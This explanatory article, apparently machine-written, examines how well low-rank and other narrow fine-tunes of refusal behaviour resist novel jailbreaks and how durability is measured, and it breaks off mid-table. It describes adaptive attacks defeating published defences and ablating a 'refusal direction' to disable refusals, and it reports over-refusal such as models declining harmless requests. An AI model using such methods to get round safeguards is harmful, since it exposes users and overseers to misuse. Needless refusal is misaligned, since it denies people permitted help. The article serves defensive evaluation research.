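# How well low-rank and other narrow fine-tunes of refusal behaviour hold up against new attacks

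## Refusals, adapters and the meaning of durability

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers train it further on examples of how an assistant should answer, including some that show which requests to decline. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request as harmful. Users have been finding ways around refusals since ChatGPT was released, and developers have been fixing the weaknesses they find.

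A developer can patch a model's refusal behaviour by training a small set of added weights on a narrow set of examples, such as a few hundred harmful requests paired with the refusals they should get, while leaving the original weights unchanged. The added weights are usually a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Such a patch can work very well on requests like those in the training set. Durability is harder to achieve. It is the degree to which the change persists when attackers try something the examples did not contain, when requests arrive in an unfamiliar form, or when somebody trains the model again.

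### How a chat model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token, which leaves it able to continue almost any document, including harmful ones. Most refusal behaviour comes from later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts paired with good replies and adjust the weights to make each token of those replies more probable. If some of the prompts are harmful and are paired with refusals, the model also learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

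Many developers then also train on preferences, and *RISA* (2026) traces how these methods developed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs of better and worse replies. In another approach, the model criticises and revises its own replies, and the developers train it on the revisions.

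OpenAI long trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that a small change in wording can change which of the two a model does. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics, one worded neutrally and the other slightly more suggestive of bad intent. It answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for the safety of the output. An unsafe reply therefore scores zero however useful it is, and a refusal that offers no alternatives scores low. A model trained this way may give a safe partial answer where an older one refused, which makes it harder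 to measure safety by counting refusals.

### Jailbreaks, and two reasons they work

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, and most later work starts from these.

They call one of them competing objectives. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and on some prompts these goals conflict. When an attacker frames a harmful request so that refusing would also mean breaking an innocent-looking instruction, the model may comply despite its safety training.

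Their other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow some inputs that its safety training never reached. Safety training therefore has to cover more kinds of input as models become more capable. Their clearest example was encoded text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not interpret encoded requests and so gave few harmful answers to them, while the more capable GPT-4 could interpret them and sometimes complied.

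Both causes remain hypotheses, though Wei and colleagues tested them by removing from an attack the feature thought to make it work. The attack then mostly stopped working. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims further experimental support for mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the pair only as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers still do not understand well.

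*Jailbroken* (Wei et al.) found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3, a model from April 2023, to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack in the paper failed on it, but the model also refused a harmless control prompt with the same role-play framing. For each of the 32 harmful requests in the paper's main set, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. The model is more than three years old, and nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what its training contained. Still, a narrow fine-tune of refusals can easily produce the same result, a model that resists the attacks it was trained against but is vulnerable to others and too quick to refuse anything that resembles the training examples.

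### Fine-tuning and the low-rank adapter

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each tuned copy is as large as the original, which is 175 billion weights for GPT-3. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, either added to the model or selected from it, and freezes the rest.

Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, rests on a guess about what fine-tuning does. Most of the weights in a language model sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Hu and colleagues supposed that the change a matrix needs for a new task is much simpler than the matrix itself. They therefore left the original matrix W fixed and learned only a correction:

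W becomes W + (α/r)BA

If W takes in d_in numbers and outputs d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands those to d_out numbers. The inner dimension r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. The constant α, which the developer picks in advance, sets the strength of the correction relative to the rank. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model is initially unchanged.

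*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights a low-rank adapter trains for one matrix as r(d_in + d_out), where r is the rank. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192, or 131,072 weights, a little under 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

A low-rank correction can still be large, because rank limits the number of directions in the correction but not the size of the change along them. In a GPT-3 matrix that Hu and colleagues examined, the rank-4 correction was about twice as large overall as the rank-64 one (6.9 against 3.6, where the original matrix measured 62). Researchers also scale the correction differently. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, divide α by the square root of r, which with their α of 64 and rank of 16 multiplies BA by 16, whereas the original rule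 would have multiplied it by 4. Two rank-16 adapters can therefore differ a good deal in strength before training begins.

After training, a developer can add the correction to W and store the sum as a single matrix, so the model runs no slower than before. Subtracting the correction restores the original model.

A refusal adapter is an adapter trained to make refusals of harmful requests more reliable, and it can require very little training. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a paper on models that call external tools, describes one trained on 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, paired in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The adapter covered seven matrices in each layer, and its rank and α were both 16, so the multiplier was 1. Training made three passes over the 160 examples in effective batches of eight, for a total of 60 weight updates.

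Other parameter-efficient methods put the trainable weights elsewhere. Soft prompts are trainable vectors placed among the input tokens, which leaves less room for text. Bottleneck adapters are small layers added between the existing ones, and they slow the model somewhat because it has to run them in sequence. Some developers train only the attention weights, which move information between tokens. Hu and colleagues applied their low-rank corrections only to these weights and froze the feedforward layers.

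### Two kinds of narrow fine-tune

Narrow fine-tuning is further training on examples of one behaviour or task. Developers sometimes use it to strengthen refusals, as with the adapter just described. When they use it for something else, such as summarising medical notes or teaching a house style for customer service, refusals can change as a side effect.

The side effect is unsurprising, because supervised fine-tuning minimises error only on the examples in the training set. If none of them contains a harmful request, no term in the loss preserves the model's original refusal behaviour, and the model may come to refuse more or less often without this affecting the training error. Likewise, if the training set contains only refusals, no term preserves helpfulness.

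### What a fine-tuned refusal has to survive

Novel attacks are the obvious challenge. An attack is novel if the fine-tuning data contained nothing of its kind, and familiar otherwise, regardless of its age. For example, a jailbreak that has circulated for years is novel to an adapter whose harmful training examples were all plain requests.

Narrowly fine-tuned models can do well on prompts like their training data and still do poorly on new attacks. Alderete and colleagues trained small models of 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe, some with LoRA and some with full fine-tuning. They compared these with a much larger model that was given only written instructions. All the small models beat it on test prompts from the same source as the training data, but they trailed it by 8 to 23 percentage points on adversarial jailbreaks. They also flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts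 that looked harmful, while the larger model flagged 2–3%. These were classifiers, not chat models, so the figures do not apply to refusals. But the weakness appeared with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which is some reason to suspect the narrow training data more than the low rank.

An attacker doesn't need ingenuity to send inputs that differ from the training examples. The request may come in another language, in encoded text, or at the end of a long conversation, when all the training examples were single questions in English. This is mismatched generalisation again, and it can make a patch fail even where the original safety training held. Developers have claimed that safety training carries over from one language to another, but Wei and colleagues took the success of encoded-text attacks as a reason for caution about how far it does. Conversation length matters enough that Anthropic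 reported single-turn and multi-turn tests separately in its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5. The adapter in *Before Retrieval Begins* faced a shift by design, since its training examples contained no tool calls.

Later changes to the weights are a different problem, because the model itself changes and the prompt may be ordinary. Someone might fine-tune the model for a new task, merge in a second adapter, or compress the weights to save memory. Even routine handling of an adapter can involve a small change of this kind. *Before Retrieval Begins*, for example, trained its adapter on a 4-bit compressed copy of the model and then merged it into the 16-bit original.

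The effects of two fine-tunes can also depend on their order, even when both concern refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models fine-tuned once to refuse harmful requests and once to decline questions they could not answer. When the safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests at high rates but lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy. When it came last, they kept both and still refused as intended.

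### Attack success and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. A low rate does not always mean that the model refused, because it may have misunderstood an encoded request and replied with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing when a safe and plausible answer was possible. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the test that many papers still use, has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 warned the user about illegal substances. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues attribute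 this to oversensitivity to particular words.

The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate have to be read together, because a model can score zero on the first by refusing everything and zero on the second by answering everything. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) produced a model close to the first extreme in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, when they fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only on refusals of jailbreaks. Attack success on one set of jailbreaks fell from 18.3% to 0.05%, but the model's score on a standard knowledge test fell from 54 to 9. The same training badly damaged one of the two other models they tried. When they read the replies, they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions.

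Across 32 models from 2024 or earlier, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and over-refusing harmless ones. Anthropic found a similar pattern on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Recent models can sometimes avoid this tradeoff. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

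Two numbers may still be too few. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, gave Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, three kinds of safety training. They trained all the weights, so these are not results for adapters, but they measured attack success on two sets of attacks and over-refusal on XSTest:

| Training of Gemma-2-9B | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
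|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Examples of good replies | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference pairs (ORPO) | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

On StrongREJECT and XSTest alone, the version trained on written reasoning looks like the better choice, because it seems to have stopped most attacks with almost no effect on how it handled harmless prompts. But more than a third of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, which Nguyen and colleagues used to test unfamiliar jailbreaks, still got through. The preference-trained version stopped nearly all attacks but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts in XSTest. That figure may overstate how often it would refuse harmless requests in ordinary use, because XSTest consists of prompts chosen to look dangerous, which are far less common in ordinary traffic.

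Comparisons within one such table are fairly reliable because the same people ran the same attacks with the same judge, but comparisons across papers are much less reliable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

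## How durability is measured

Two refusal adapters can both reduce attack success to 5% and still differ greatly in durability, because the figure depends on which attacks the researchers tried. The easiest test uses other prompts from the same collection as the training examples. In the hardest test, skilled people who know how the defence works try to get around it.

### New prompts from the same source

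In the weakest test, researchers shuffle one collection of attack prompts, train on most of it and test on the rest. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues used this test in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) on a low-rank adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features out of many possible ones. They averaged the features active when jailbreaks failed, then trained a rank-4 adapter on the attention matrices of the earlier layers so that jailbreaks that had succeeded would produce features closer to that average.

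They drew 9,938 prompts at random from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection, and split them 80/20. On the 1,988 test prompts, the adapter cut the model's compliance rate from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.09%, and over-refusal on OR-Bench went from 3.5% to 3.0%.

The adapter clearly did more than memorise its training prompts. But the test prompts came from the same generator and used the same tactics and much the same style. If a collection contains several rewrites of one request, a random split will also put some in the training set and some in the test set. The 7% figure is quite a precise estimate for further WildJailbreak prompts, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, but it is almost no guide to how the adapter would handle an attack that WildJailbreak doesn't contain.

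The same problem affects the paper's comparison with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a ready-made classifier that flagged only 48.3% of the prompts. The adapter had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of prompts from the same collection. Suresh and colleagues suggest red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, to check whether models trained this way withstand targeted attacks.

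### New requests and new kinds of attack

A somewhat harder test keeps the attacks and changes the harmful requests. A researcher might train an adapter on 80 requests wrapped in a role-play story, then test it on 80 different requests wrapped in the same story. If the model refuses the new requests, it has not just memorised the old ones. But it may have learned either to recognise harmful intent under the story or to refuse anything wrapped in that story. The researcher can distinguish these by putting harmless requests into the same story, as Wei and colleagues did with Claude v1.3.

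To measure how well a model resists new attacks, researchers have to leave whole families of attack, such as all role play or all encoded text, out of the training data. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, treat held-out attacks as proxies for unforeseen ones.

An attack held out of training is a better proxy for new attacks the more it differs from the attacks used in training. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been treated with various methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Three underlying components explained 89% of the variation in attack success, and attacks with similar algorithms tended to cluster together. The study tested knowledge removal, so attacks on refusals might cluster differently. Still, if an adapter is trained on one attack, its resistance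 to a similar attack is weak evidence of durability.

The existing contents of the training data also matter. Alderete and colleagues noticed that the training set for their prompt classifiers included some jailbreak templates, so they describe WildJailbreak as a test of synthetic adversarial rewrites, not of jailbreaking in general. Prior exposure is harder to establish for chat models because developers rarely publish their safety training data. An attack missing from the adapter's training data may have been in the underlying model's, in which case a refusal is partly due to the original training.

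### Adaptive attackers

All the tests so far are static, meaning that they use a fixed list of attack prompts chosen before the defence existed or without regard to it. A real attacker can see how the defended model responds and change the attack accordingly. A person or program that does this is called an adaptive attacker.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, tuning their methods to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

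| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, and 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
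| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tried for Data Sentinel, 76% for MELON |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than static ones. The static attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two prompting defences, and MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark. Success also depended on what the attacker knew. Against MELON, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of how it worked.

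Nasr and colleagues mainly argue that language model researchers have forgotten a lesson from computer security and from earlier work on image classifiers. A defence has to withstand the strongest attacker who knows about it, and old prompts that worked on some other model are a poor substitute for that attacker. Existing datasets of attacks are small, so developers easily overfit to them. In most of machine learning, a model that overfits to familiar cases can still be partly useful, but attackers will look for unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

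They also use the history of image classifiers to explain why training on known attacks fails. Training classifiers against a fixed set of precomputed attacks gave protection that quickly collapsed. Robustness improved meaningfully only when training kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and then only for the kinds of attack it generated. Training a refusal adapter on a fixed list of examples resembles training a classifier on precomputed attacks.

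That is an analogy, though, and the experiments bear on refusal adapters less directly than the headline suggests. Most of the 12 defences were built for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads on a user's behalf. Only three involved training the chat model further on attacks, and one of those, Circuit Breakers, was designed for jailbreaks. The tests also differed between defences, so the table does not rank them.

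A more general objection is that the attackers had a great deal of computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept this, but say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They think a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. That seems right for a system where a single failure would be very serious. But most people who misuse a chatbot don't have a cluster of GPUs, so a defence that makes attacks require much more computing power may be worth having even if attacks with unlimited computing power always succeed. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

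Passing such a test means that a particular attacker, with a particular budget and knowledge of the defence, failed to break it. Che and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. A failed search is more informative if it was a serious one, so a paper should report the attacker's budget and access. An attacker who can read the weights has more information than one who sees only the model's replies.

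Che and colleagues also propose building in a safety margin by testing models under harsher conditions than expected in use. They let the attacker tamper with the model's activations or weights as well as change the prompt. They tested the best version of a model from each of eight knowledge-removal methods, and in every case the strongest tampering attack recovered more of the knowledge than the strongest of five prompt attacks. A model that resisted tampering would therefore probably resist unfamiliar prompts too, but one that fails under tampering may still be adequate behind an interface that accepts only text.

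### Human red-teamers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants succeeded in every scenario they were given, despite limited information about the target and limited feedback from it. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants collectively in 100%.

The 100% counts the participants' successes collectively, so it does not mean that a typical participant succeeded. Hundreds of people with different ideas also get many more chances than one search procedure. The paper gives counts of successful human attacks, such as 265 against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON, but without the number of attempts, these are weak evidence of how hard a defence was to beat. The competition does establish that a defence can resist the automated attack and still fail against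 people.

Human testing is the strongest test on this scale, but "human red-teaming" can mean anything from ten volunteers with an afternoon each to specialists with the defence's source code and a month to study it. Nasr and colleagues want companies to give red-teamers details of every defence. They advise academics, who can rarely afford a competition, to try for some time to break their own defence by hand and to release it in a form that others can easily attack.

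### Relative drop and retained effect

To compare familiar with novel attacks, one can start with how far an adapter reduces each:

relative drop = 1 − (attack success after ÷ attack success before)

The retained effect is then the share of the improvement that carries over:

retained effect = relative drop on novel attacks ÷ relative drop on familiar attacks

Suppose an adapter cuts attack success from 60% to 6% on familiar attacks and from 50% to 30% on novel ones. The relative drops are 0.90 and 0.40, so the retained effect is 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.44. A value of 1 means the adapter reduced success by the same proportion on both, 0 means it had no effect on novel attacks, and a negative value means it made novel attacks more successful.

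The ratio is convenient, but several quite different adapters can get a good score. The numbers here are all invented:

| Adapter | Familiar attacks, before and after | Novel attacks, before and after | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on familiar attacks only | 60% → 6% | 50% → 30% | 0.44 |
| Weak on everything | 60% → 48% | 50% → 40% | 1.00 |
| Tested on novel attacks that rarely worked anyway | 60% → 6% | 4% → 2% | 0.56 |
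| Refuses every request | 60% → 0% | 50% → 0% | 1.00 |

The adapter that is weak on everything scores a perfect 1.00 because it reduces both kinds of attack by the same small proportion, although it leaves more novel attacks working than the first adapter does. In the third row, the baseline is too low for the ratio to be reliable. With 100 test prompts, a fall from 4% to 2% means two fewer successes, which could easily be chance, yet the ratio makes this adapter look more durable than the first. If the novel attacks never worked on the original model, calculating the relative drop requires dividing by zero, so the ratio is undefined. The last adapter also scores 1.00, even though it is useless as an assistant.

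Nguyen and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. If we treat StrongREJECT as the familiar set and WildJailbreak as the novel one, though they were not designed as such a pair, the retained effect is about 0.39 for training on written reasoning and about 0.94 for preference training. But the preference-trained model also refused far more harmless prompts than the reasoning-trained one. The retained effect is therefore worth reporting only alongside the four attack success rates used to calculate it and the over-refusal rates before and after training.

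Even the relative drop doesn't show whether an adapter made the model vulnerable to prompts it had previously resisted. For Suresh and colleagues' adapter, the drop is 1 − 7/46, or about 0.85, but they also report that 90.39% of the test jailbreaks that had worked on the original model no longer did. About 914 of the 1,988 prompts worked originally, so about 88 of those still worked. Yet 7% of 1,988 is about 139. If the rounded figures are right, roughly 50 prompts that had failed against the original model succeeded against the adapted one. The adapter blocked many more, around 800, but a developer would want to know what those 50 had in common.

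### Chance, repeated attempts and random seeds

If no attack succeeds in 98 trials, the true success rate may still be above zero. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, then has an upper limit of z² ÷ (n + z²), where n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For 98 trials, the limit is about 3.8%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take around 3,800 trials without a success.

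These small rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 3.8% per attempt, it is about 98%. A test with no successes in 98 trials is compatible with a 3.8% rate, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts could still be almost certain to break the model.

Attempts are seldom fully independent. A model that always picks its most probable next token will normally give the same reply to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt gains nothing. An average success rate of 1% might also mean that the model always answers one harmful request in a hundred and never answers the other 99, however often the attacker tries. But an adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be better than the first. The independent case is a useful reference point,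 but researchers who care about persistent attackers should measure success after many attempts directly.

More test prompts reduce sampling error but not variation between training runs. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Alderete and colleagues trained most of their classifiers with 15 different seeds each. On test prompts from the same source as the training data, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was at most 2 percentage points. For over-refusal on harmless prompts from an unfamiliar source, the standard deviation was between 8.8 and 19.6 points.

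The largest figure is for a classifier trained with LoRA, which flagged 37.9% of the harmless prompts on average. Each run was tested on 15,000 of them, so its sampling error was less than one percentage point. But two runs that differed only in their seeds could easily be 20 or 30 points apart. If two training methods both varied this much, comparing one run of each would be nearly useless for over-refusal. Even with 15 runs of each, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 14 points either way.

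These were classifiers, and chat models with refusal adapters may well vary less. Training the same adapter several times would show whether they do, but Suresh and colleagues, for instance, give their 7% without any spread across seeds. In a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues, which Alderete and colleagues cite, comparisons based on a single run of each method declared a false improvement about one time in ten and missed about three in four real ones.

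Researchers can also overestimate durability by picking whichever version scores best on the test set. Alderete and colleagues scored five learning rates on the test set and calculated that picking the best would raise the score by about 1 point through luck alone, so they made the choice on a separate validation set. The same problem arises when a developer trains ten refusal adapters, runs the novel attacks on all of them and publishes the one that did best. Because those attacks helped select the adapter, they are no longer an unbiased test of it.

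### Overlap between training and test prompts

A test can also be easier than it looks because some of its prompts were in the training data. Alderete and colleagues checked the released files of Aegis 2.0, a widely used set of safety-labelled prompts, and found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows repeated a prompt from the training set. For 34 of these, the two copies had different labels, so a model that memorised the training label would get the test answer wrong. The researchers removed the duplicates before scoring. About a third of the prompts in a collection of forum posts they also used appeared in the Aegis training data, even though different people had assembled the two sets.

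Suresh and colleagues report 8,012 training prompts and 1,988 test prompts, a total of 10,000, but say that both sets came from a subset of 9,938. The 8,012 is probably a slip, since 80% of 9,938 is about 7,950. If it isn't, at least 62 prompts were in both sets, which would be too few to explain a fall from 46% to 7%.

Paraphrases and separate datasets with a common origin are harder to find than exact duplicates. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) trained a detector of harmful prompts on the WildGuardMix dataset and tested it on others, including WildJailbreak. Its best version scored 98.4 out of 100 on WildJailbreak but 74.6 on ToxicChat, which consists of real user traffic. Several of the same people created WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so similar prompts in the two may explain some of the gap. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because three of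 the four ready-made detectors in the paper also did worse on ToxicChat, whose labels may be harder to predict.

A careful test would remove both exact copies and close paraphrases of training prompts, then report the score on the remaining prompts. It would also report separate results for the test prompts that least resemble the training data. If attacks succeed much more often on those prompts, the average over the whole test set overstates how well the fine-tune holds up.

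### Errors by automatic judges

Researchers usually have another language model decide which replies are harmful, because there can be hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read. Suresh and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to score each reply from 1 to 5, and counted a score of 3 or more as a successful jailbreak. Their scoring guide defines a 3 as a reply that engages with the request without proper caution but is not glaringly inappropriate. A threshold of 4 would have produced fewer successes both before and after training, and the relative drop might have been larger or smaller.

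Judges' mistakes matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge misses 10% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is 60%, the measured rate will be 56%, which is close enough for most purposes. If an adapter then cuts the true rate to 1%, the measured rate will be nearly 6%, and most of the counted successes will be false alarms. The measured relative drop would be 0.90 when the real one was 0.98. If the judge misses more harmful replies in unfamiliar formats, false alarms will make up a larger share of the successes counted for novel attacks. That makes the measured drop on those attacks smaller, which lowers the retained effect.

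An adaptive attacker makes this worse, because a program that searches for replies the judge will score as harmful may find harmless replies that the judge scores wrongly. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason, and one of their main lessons is that automatic judges can be unreliable.

Judges may also disagree because they measure different things. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, scored the same fine-tuned models with Llama Guard, which checks for harmful content, and with a judge that checks for compliance. The two sets of scores did not match, which makes sense because a model can comply with a suspicious request and still write something harmless. Two papers might therefore reach different conclusions about the same adapter even if neither judge made a mistake.

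The labels on the test prompts are also uncertain. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o classify prompts as innocuous, dual-use or harmful based on the user's apparent intent. They checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 78% of them.

### Whether the model still works

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found one judging problem when they fine-tuned four small open models with LoRA on several datasets of harmless tasks. Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, call for answers of a single letter or word, and some of the resulting models then answered almost everything that way, including harmful requests. A single letter is useless to an attacker who wants dangerous instructions, but Llama Guard marked many such replies as unsafe. As a result, the models' lost ability to hold a conversation was measured as a loss of safety.

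The opposite error is also possible. If the judge correctly treats nonsense as harmless, a model that writes only nonsense will have an attack success rate of zero. Two of the knowledge-removal methods that Che and colleagues tested seemed to work partly by damaging the model's ability to write. After training with GradDiff, Llama 3 8B's score on questions about hazardous biology fell from 70% to 25%, which is what guessing would give. But its score on a test of long written answers also fell, from 0.78 to 0.13, and when Che and colleagues read the output, they found that the model often had trouble writing fluently. The other method, TAR, had much the same problem.

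Che and colleagues therefore subtracted the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge and scaled the result so that 1 was ideal. On this measure GradDiff got 0.17 and TAR 0.09, while the best method got 0.96. The team gave the test of written answers half the weight for general ability because it was the only one of their three tests that measured fluency. The GradDiff model still scored 52% on MMLU, compared with 64% for the original, so a researcher who checked only multiple-choice questions would have seen a moderate decline and missed that the model could barely write.

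This is a reason to be cautious about safety papers whose only check on capability is MMLU. Suresh and colleagues added an over-refusal test, which would catch a model that refused everything but might miss one that answered harmless requests with nonsense. The replies they print are fluent, so their adapter probably did not break the model in this way. Scoring the quality of its answers to ordinary requests before and after training would have been a more direct check. For harmful requests, it helps to count refusals, safe partial answers and incoherent replies separately, since all three lower the attack success rate but only the first two are signs that the safety training worked.

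## What a small update changes inside the model

A refusal adapter works by changing the model's activations, the numbers the model calculates for each token at each layer. Refusal appears as a fairly simple pattern in those numbers, which helps explain why a small adapter can change refusals substantially and why the change may not carry over to a reworded request.

### The refusal direction

Each layer of a language model reads a list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in this stream. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group, at each layer and at the token positions just after the instruction. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

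r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a small validation set while changing the model's other behaviour least.

The averages alone don't show that the direction causes refusals, because harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary. Arditi and colleagues therefore changed the activations in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Without these changes, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the component along r from every activation made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

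A permanent rank-one change to the relevant weight matrices had the same effect as removing the direction. A low-rank update can therefore change refusals drastically, at least when it disables them. Making refusals reliable may well be harder, because the model then has to recognise every kind of harmful request, which isn't necessary for disabling one shared mechanism.

### More than one direction

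Some of the same experiments suggest that something in the model besides the single direction can also produce refusals. After the rank-one change, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests from the HarmBench test set without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but to only 22.6% with its default one. Qwen 7B showed no such difference.

Later work found more structure. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, describes two such results. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones containing infinitely many directions, each of which can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model stops refusing but still represents the request as harmful. This is mildly encouraging for refusal adapters, because the information they need may still be present during a new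 attack. But training an adapter only on plain requests doesn't specifically teach it to use that information.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, and the directions for safety-related refusals were more alike. But pushing the activations along any of these directions gave much the same tradeoff between refusal and over-refusal. The paper's proposed explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, while other features mostly shape how the model words them.

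More refusal directions don't necessarily make a model harder to break. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), removing one direction sharply raised attack success in all four models tested, so the other directions didn't act as backups. Six different jailbreaks also weakened the activation along that direction, by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong call this kind of refusal fail-open, because the model answers the request when one part fails.

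### A toy rank-1 update

A toy example shows how an adapter can respond to one wording and miss another. In a LoRA of rank 1, the correction BA has one column u and one row vᵀ, so for an input x it adds

(v·x)u

to the layer's output. If v has length 1, then v·x is the component of x along v. The vector v determines which inputs trigger the correction, and u determines what the correction does. Suppose that u points along the refusal direction, that the model refuses when the push is at least 2, and that the original model contributes nothing. All the numbers are invented:

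| Prompt | v·x | Push towards refusal | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 4 | 4u | Refusal |
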